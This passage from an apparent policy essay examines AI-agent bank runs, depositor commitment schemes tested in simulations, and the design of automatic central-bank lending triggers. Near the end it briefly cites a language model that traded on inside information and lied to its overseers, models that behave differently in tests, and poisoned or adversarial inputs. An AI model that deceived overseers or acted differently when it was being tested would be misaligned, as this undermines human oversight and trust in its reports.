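It did test voluntary commitments, in which depositors agree to lock in their money. The table shows how many of 35 simulated banks survived under each arrangement.

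| Arrangement | Can a committed depositor leave? | Banks that survived |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | – | 8 |
| The bank pays depositors to commit | No | 19 |
| The bank asks without paying | Yes, after one round's notice | 25 |
| Depositors form a coalition | Yes, after notice, but they cannot rejoin | 26 |

Paying depositors worked least well of the three. The promised payments added to what the bank owed, so the bank made fewer offers. Depositors locked in an average of 8.9 of the 15 units of deposits, compared with 11.9 under coalitions. One depositor outside any agreement cited the certified total of other depositors' commitments and the absence of withdrawals as a reason to stay.

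Early commitments seemed to matter most. Across FRAIL's different games, Fu and colleagues found that 82% succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Part of this gap may arise because models that are less likely to run also commit more. With the two GPT models, most banks failed even with coalitions, and results were only slightly better with unpaid agreements, under which three of ten banks survived.

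Real companies can already make a similar commitment with a term deposit, which they cannot withdraw for a fixed period without a penalty. If they locked in $20 million of the $60 million at risk, the bank could pay out the rest at any speed without a gate. In calm times, an agent could keep enough in checking for wages and bills and put the rest in term deposits with different end dates. A bank that stayed in trouble would still lose the money as the deposits came due, but over weeks or months instead of minutes.

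## Could support start automatically?

A triggered facility would lend a bank what it needed to pay withdrawals as soon as a measure such as hourly outflows passed a set limit. Withdrawal gates, by contrast, slow a run by keeping customers from their money.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that central banks will need such facilities because AI will make crises too fast for committees. Jón Danielsson is a finance professor at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann a researcher at the Bank of Canada. The evidence supports some of their premises much better than others.

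### Would officials really be too slow?

Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once lasted days or weeks to play out in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to keep its risky assets or sell them and hoard cash. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so an AI system that decides to sell will do so immediately.

Their arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements, and mostly concern banks' own systems, not customers' agents. Deposit runs took hours in 2023 without any AI, but for runs to take only minutes, most large depositors would have to stop requiring a second approval for payments.

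Their reasoning also implies that a trigger might go untested for years, which is a problem for anyone designing one. AI systems that expect a shock to pass will buy what others are selling, so small shocks should fade sooner and large ones should get worse.

Danielsson and Uthemann also think that officials who deliberate will act too late. The American guarantee of March 2023 took about two days to approve, which supports their view. But SVB couldn't get a loan mainly because its collateral was in the wrong place, so an automatic facility would have had little to lend against.

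Ordinary lending was fast enough for most banks in 2023. Cipriani and colleagues found that all 22 banks that suffered runs borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, and some also borrowed from the Fed. Most borrowed more than they had lost. But they had two days to borrow, which a bank that loses its cash in 11 minutes would not have.

One premise is that a private AI system will consider how the central bank is likely to respond, and may run sooner if it expects a slow response. Keeping a person in charge of the decision to provide support could therefore make a crisis more likely. This is consistent with Diamond's theory and with the language models' choices in the mutual fund experiment, but no one has tested whether AI depositors would trust a facility that starts automatically.

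Danielsson and Uthemann's last premise, that authorities need powerful AI of their own, is the weakest. They imagine a central bank system that would query banks' AI systems over direct data links to find out how they would react to a shock or a rescue. It would then simulate several responses and carry out the best one, with or without human supervision.

Yet they also explain that AI is least reliable in a crisis because every crisis differs from earlier ones, so the data needed to predict it don't exist until too late. An AI system choosing between rescues would have this problem. The banks' systems might also give misleading answers. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers, and Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. A fixed trigger, by contrast, only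 requires measuring what has already happened.

### The terms of an automatic loan

In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, at a high rate and against good collateral. A triggered facility would commit the central bank to do this in a contract signed before the panic.

The table gives possible terms for the made-up bank, assuming that $60 million of its $95 million in deposits is uninsured. The bank has $10 million in cash. It has pledged all its bonds and loans to the central bank, which would lend up to $72.3 million against them.

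| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Net outflow of more than $4 million in an hour or $8 million in a day |
| Support | A loan that grows as the bank needs money for withdrawals |
| Cap | $50 million, enough with the bank's cash to pay every uninsured depositor |
| Price | 6% a year, when the central bank pays 5% on money left with it |
| End date | Ten business days, unless officials extend the loan |

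Now suppose that uninsured deposits leave at a rate of 1 per hour. The outflow passes $4 million after about four minutes, which leaves seven minutes for the loan to arrive before the bank runs out of cash. After an hour, customers have withdrawn $38 million, $28 million of it funded by the central bank. The bank can pay even if everyone leaves, and the full $50 million loan then costs it about $8,200 a day in interest.

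The daily limit is for slower runs. At a rate of 1 per day, only $2.4 million leaves in the first hour, so the hourly limit is never reached. The outflow reaches the daily limit of $8 million after about three and a half hours, an hour before the bank runs out of cash.

Ten business days would not be long enough for the bank to recover. Cipriani and colleagues found that in 2023 the average surviving bank needed until the end of June to win back its lost deposits, and had to pay much higher interest rates to do so. If the made-up bank kept the whole loan for three and a half months, it would owe $875,000 in interest, or 17.5% of its equity. The automatic loan would mainly give officials time to decide whether the bank deserves a longer one.

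### A false alarm

On another day, one customer pays $6 million for a warehouse. The payment exceeds the hourly limit, so the facility opens even though there is no run. The bank still has $4 million in cash, so it doesn't borrow, and the false alarm costs it nothing. If the facility had paid out the full $50 million at once, the bank could have left the money at the central bank and lost about $1,400 a day on the difference between the interest it paid and earned.

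The greater danger is that other customers, or their agents, learn that the facility has opened and take it as a sign of trouble. That would put $54 million of deposits at risk, which the bank's cash and the $50 million loan could just cover. If the cap were $30 million, the bank would have only $34 million to pay out and would last about an hour at the faster rate, so a warehouse purchase could cause a sound bank to fail. This is a strong reason either to make an automatic loan large enough to cover everyone who might leave or not to offer one.

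Officials could reduce false alarms by starting automatic support only when several customers leave at the same time. But at a bank with a few very large depositors, such as Signature, that rule might miss the start of a real run.

### What should set it off?

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest starting the support when certain market indicators reach a threshold. Share prices would have been a poor choice in March 2023. Cipriani and colleagues report that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% suffered a run. A trigger at that level would have given 21 false alarms and missed 13 of the 22 runs, including the runs at four banks without publicly traded shares.

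Payments are a better measure because they record money actually leaving. The Fed can see the time, amount, sending bank and receiving bank of every Fedwire transfer. In 2023, the largest banks, which were receiving much of the money, apparently reacted to the same flows. On Monday, March 13, they cut their payments to the banks in trouble but not to other banks.

Even so, false alarms would be common. Cipriani and colleagues applied their test for runs to 663 banks. If each bank met the test without having a run just once every ten years, a national trigger would go off falsely about 66 times a year.

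The method also works badly for small banks. About 2,500 other banks on Fedwire sent fewer than 30 payments a day on average, so one house purchase could look like a run. Nearly 1,300 more were not active on Fedwire at all. For them a trigger would need data from the banks themselves.

### Lending that is nearly automatic already

Several central banks have standing facilities, which lend at a posted price to any bank that meets the conditions. These facilities differ in how much of the process depends on people.

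| Facility | What starts the loan | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fed's discount window | A request from an authorized employee | Whether the bank is healthy enough, and whether to lend |
| Bank of England's Discount Window Facility | A request by midday | Whether the bank meets the conditions |
| Australia's Committed Liquidity Facility, 2015 to 2022 | A request, under a credit line for which the bank paid a yearly fee | Whether the bank's assets exceeded its debts |
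| Euro-area central bank credit through T2 | A payment larger than the bank's own balance | Which collateral counts, and whether to cut off a bank |

The euro area comes closest to lending that starts automatically. A bank with collateral at its national central bank can overdraw its account there during the day without asking. If the account is still overdrawn in the evening, the central bank treats this as a request for an overnight loan. Because withdrawals start the lending, nobody has to choose a threshold or distinguish a run from an ordinary large payment, such as a warehouse purchase.

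The arrangement still has gaps. T2 closes on weekends, when banks have to cover instant payments from money they set aside earlier. Many business loans don't qualify as collateral, and a bank without enough eligible collateral has to ask for emergency liquidity assistance, which officials grant case by case.

The Fed could do something similar. It already allows overdrafts during the day, and it could convert an evening overdraft into a discount window loan whenever the bank had pledged enough collateral. Banks could then borrow without making a request or a telephone call, or meeting the evening deadline. This would be a much smaller step than a facility run by AI.

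A temporary guarantee of all deposits at a bank could also start automatically. It would need no collateral, and customers would not fear losing money if they trusted it. But the insurer would have to cover any shortfall at the bank, and customers who were still worried would run just before the guarantee expired, for example on day 29 of 30. In the United States, such a guarantee would need a new law, because the systemic risk exception covers only banks that have already failed.

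### Is the bank solvent?

A computer can check a bank's solvency in a second, but officials must first decide, possibly years ahead, which figures it should use. An automatic facility that used SVB's reported equity would have lent to it. One that first subtracted the losses on SVB's bonds might well have refused, because less than $1 billion of equity would have remained.

Mistakes in either direction are expensive. Suppose the authorities close the made-up bank although its loans are good, and sell the loans in a hurry for $45 million instead of $50 million. The bank then has $89 million of assets against $95 million of deposits, and the insurance fund bears $2.2 million of the $6 million gap. An automatic loan would have saved the fund this money.

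But if the bank's loans are really worth only $35 million, the automatic loan lets the uninsured depositors withdraw all their money. As in the earlier example, the fund then loses $10.1 million more than if the authorities had closed the bank at once.

With these numbers, automatic lending saves the fund money only if fewer than about 18% of the banks that receive it are insolvent. Two of the 22 banks that had runs in March 2023 failed soon after, or 9%, and counting First Republic, which failed in May, raises the share to about 14%. That is uncomfortably close to 18%, though a bank can fail without being insolvent. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to a sound bank's borrowers and to other banks.

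Automatic loans thus look better in a general panic than in a run on one bank that depositors have good reason to distrust. Supervisors could keep a list of eligible banks, updated after each examination, and only those banks would get automatic loans. Supervisors would have to keep the list secret or accept that removing a bank might start a run on it. But if the list is secret, a depositor's agent can't confirm that the bank will get a loan, and that confirmation is what should keep the agent from withdrawing the deposit.

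### Setting it off on purpose

A public trigger is safer for lending to a bank than for stopping withdrawals in one respect. Agents that expect withdrawals to be stopped have a reason to take their money out first, which they wouldn't have if they expected the bank to receive a sufficient loan.

Some people would still want to trigger the support deliberately. An investor who had bet on a fall in the bank's shares might move $4 million out of an account and then spread the news that the bank needed emergency support. If the loan were cheap, the bank could also trigger it with a friendly customer's help. Charging a higher rate on the loan than the central bank pays on deposits would remove the kind of profit that some banks made on the Bank Term Funding Program, but it wouldn't deter the investor.

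Forged data are a bigger danger for a facility triggered by news or market prices than for one triggered by outflows, because faking an outflow requires somebody to move real money. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, lists several ways to manipulate AI systems, including poisoned data and inputs designed to make a system misclassify them. A facility that relied on news or market prices would be exposed to these attacks.

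But hackers who got into a bank's payment system could move real money. Their transfers would look like a run, and an automatic loan would give them more to steal. In 2016 thieves sent the New York Fed 35 forged orders to transfer almost $1 billion from the Bangladeshi central bank's account. The Fed carried out five and held the rest for review. An automatic lending facility would need a similar pause for payments to suspicious recipients, even if that slowed some honest withdrawals.

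### Who answers for the money?

A bank that is sure of a loan has less reason to hold cash. The made-up bank might lend out its $10 million and depend on the central bank from the first minute of a run. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit this moral hazard by fixing the collateral and haircuts in advance. A yearly fee would also help. At the 0.15% that Australia first charged, a $50 million credit line costs $75,000 a year, or 1.5% of the bank's equity.

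A cap and an end date also limit the public's risk, but only if people believe them. In October, Pablo Hernández de Cos, head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cited the Bank of England's crisis purchases of assets as a model because it had strictly limited their size and length (Hernández de Cos, 2026, *The role of central banks in managing financial crises*). He warned that such limits might not be credible in a larger and longer crisis, according to a Hong Kong news report (信報財經新聞, *BIS:債務急升和市場變化恐令危機應對更複雜*). Depositors may reasonably expect officials to raise a cap once it starts to cause harm.

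Hernández de Cos also fears that when governments have large debts, even well-designed support can look like government spending. An automatic guarantee would make this problem severe, because American banks hold far more in uninsured deposits than the insurance fund could cover. Only Congress could credibly promise to cover the rest, so it would have to approve the rule and its limits. Officials would then answer for how they designed the trigger and whether they overrode it, rather than for each loan.

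Automatic support might be more democratic than the present arrangement, in which a few officials commit billions over a weekend. But officials can stop if they notice that a case is strange, while automatic lending would continue until somebody changed the rule.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Central banks have sometimes kept their intentions vague so that banks would not count on a rescue. After the guarantee for SVB and Signature, depositors at other banks still had to guess whether officials would protect them, and many withdrew their money on the Monday. Those payments went out throughout the day rather than in a rush at the opening, so they were not just orders left over from the weekend.

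The case for an automatic rule is therefore strongest for lending against collateral that the central bank has already checked, because waiting would yield little new information and the risk to the public is small. Unsecured guarantees and loans to banks whose soundness is in doubt require judgment. Making them automatic would mostly shift that judgment to the design of the trigger, where it is harder to see.

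### What supervisors would need to see

Payment records leave out withdrawals that customers have ordered but the bank has not yet paid, like the $100 billion at SVB. Supervisors would need to see these orders as they arrive, along with how many customers are leaving and how much collateral the bank has left.

At present they work mostly from quarterly accounts. The Fed also collects weekly balance sheets from a sample of banks, but in 2023 the sample included only 308 of the 663 banks that Cipriani and colleagues studied.

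Representative Bill Foster told regulators at a hearing on June 4, 2026, that they were not prepared for a bank run by AI agents. He imagines customers giving their agents standing orders to withdraw at the first rumor, and thinks SVB's failure could have happened in seconds.

The federal government would designate the open-source software Foster proposes, and small banks could use it for everything from accounting to regulatory reports. He told Banking Dive it would show the Fed a bank's true capital position as well as its pledgeable assets. Big banks have such systems internally, but small banks can't get them even from the companies that run their back offices. Foster wants to challenge the industry to build a first version within six months to a year, using AI coding agents for the early work.

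The software would also need common definitions. A 2022 law, the Financial Data Transparency Act, pushes regulators toward a shared reporting format, but two banks using the same format can still define a troubled mortgage differently. In that case, a dashboard could add up their figures quickly, but the total would be wrong.

Better data could save the Fed hours in the middle of the night, but the Fed still wouldn't know what a business loan is worth. Most of these loans aren't traded, so even a live figure would rest on someone's old estimate. With a shared system, one bug or successful attack could also cut off the Fed's data on thousands of banks at once. Foster replies that everyone would know which software to defend first.

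In June, Foster was still collecting business groups' reactions, which he said were all positive. According to PYMNTS's *Financial Oversight Draft Bill Gets Early Start on Democrats’ AI Agenda* (2026), he had a draft bill on financial oversight by November, an early part of the AI program Democrats are preparing for when they take control of Congress in January.

### What central banks have built so far

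Central banks have mostly built simulations. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April that it was testing AI risks, including herding, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Bank, the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank are experimenting with language model agents in a simulated market to learn which design features cause herding. Breeden suggests that central banks could one day use a "digital twin", a working model of the whole financial system, to simulate how a crisis might develop.

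The Fed has built a protocol meant to help AI agents read its public economic databases accurately and name the source, according to a speech by Fed Governor Christopher Waller reported in *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots* (Campbell, 2026). The protocol gives agents information from the Fed, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to get information from private AI systems. It might still be useful in a run if the Fed used it to publish which banks had enough pledged collateral, in a form that agents could verify.

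None of these projects lends money when an outflow passes a limit. The lending rules themselves are only starting to get attention. In October, SUERF's Vienna conference *New challenges in safeguarding financial stability and managing financial crises* (2026) held a panel on whether Bagehot's advice needs restating for an age of AI, according to its program.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that if an event is irreversible and nobody can intercept it, monitoring cannot lower its probability, and only measures taken beforehand can. A bank's failure fits that description better than a withdrawal does, because a central bank can replace withdrawn cash within minutes. The made-up bank would therefore need to pledge its loans in advance. Otherwise, the trigger would go off after four minutes, but there would be too little collateral to lend against.
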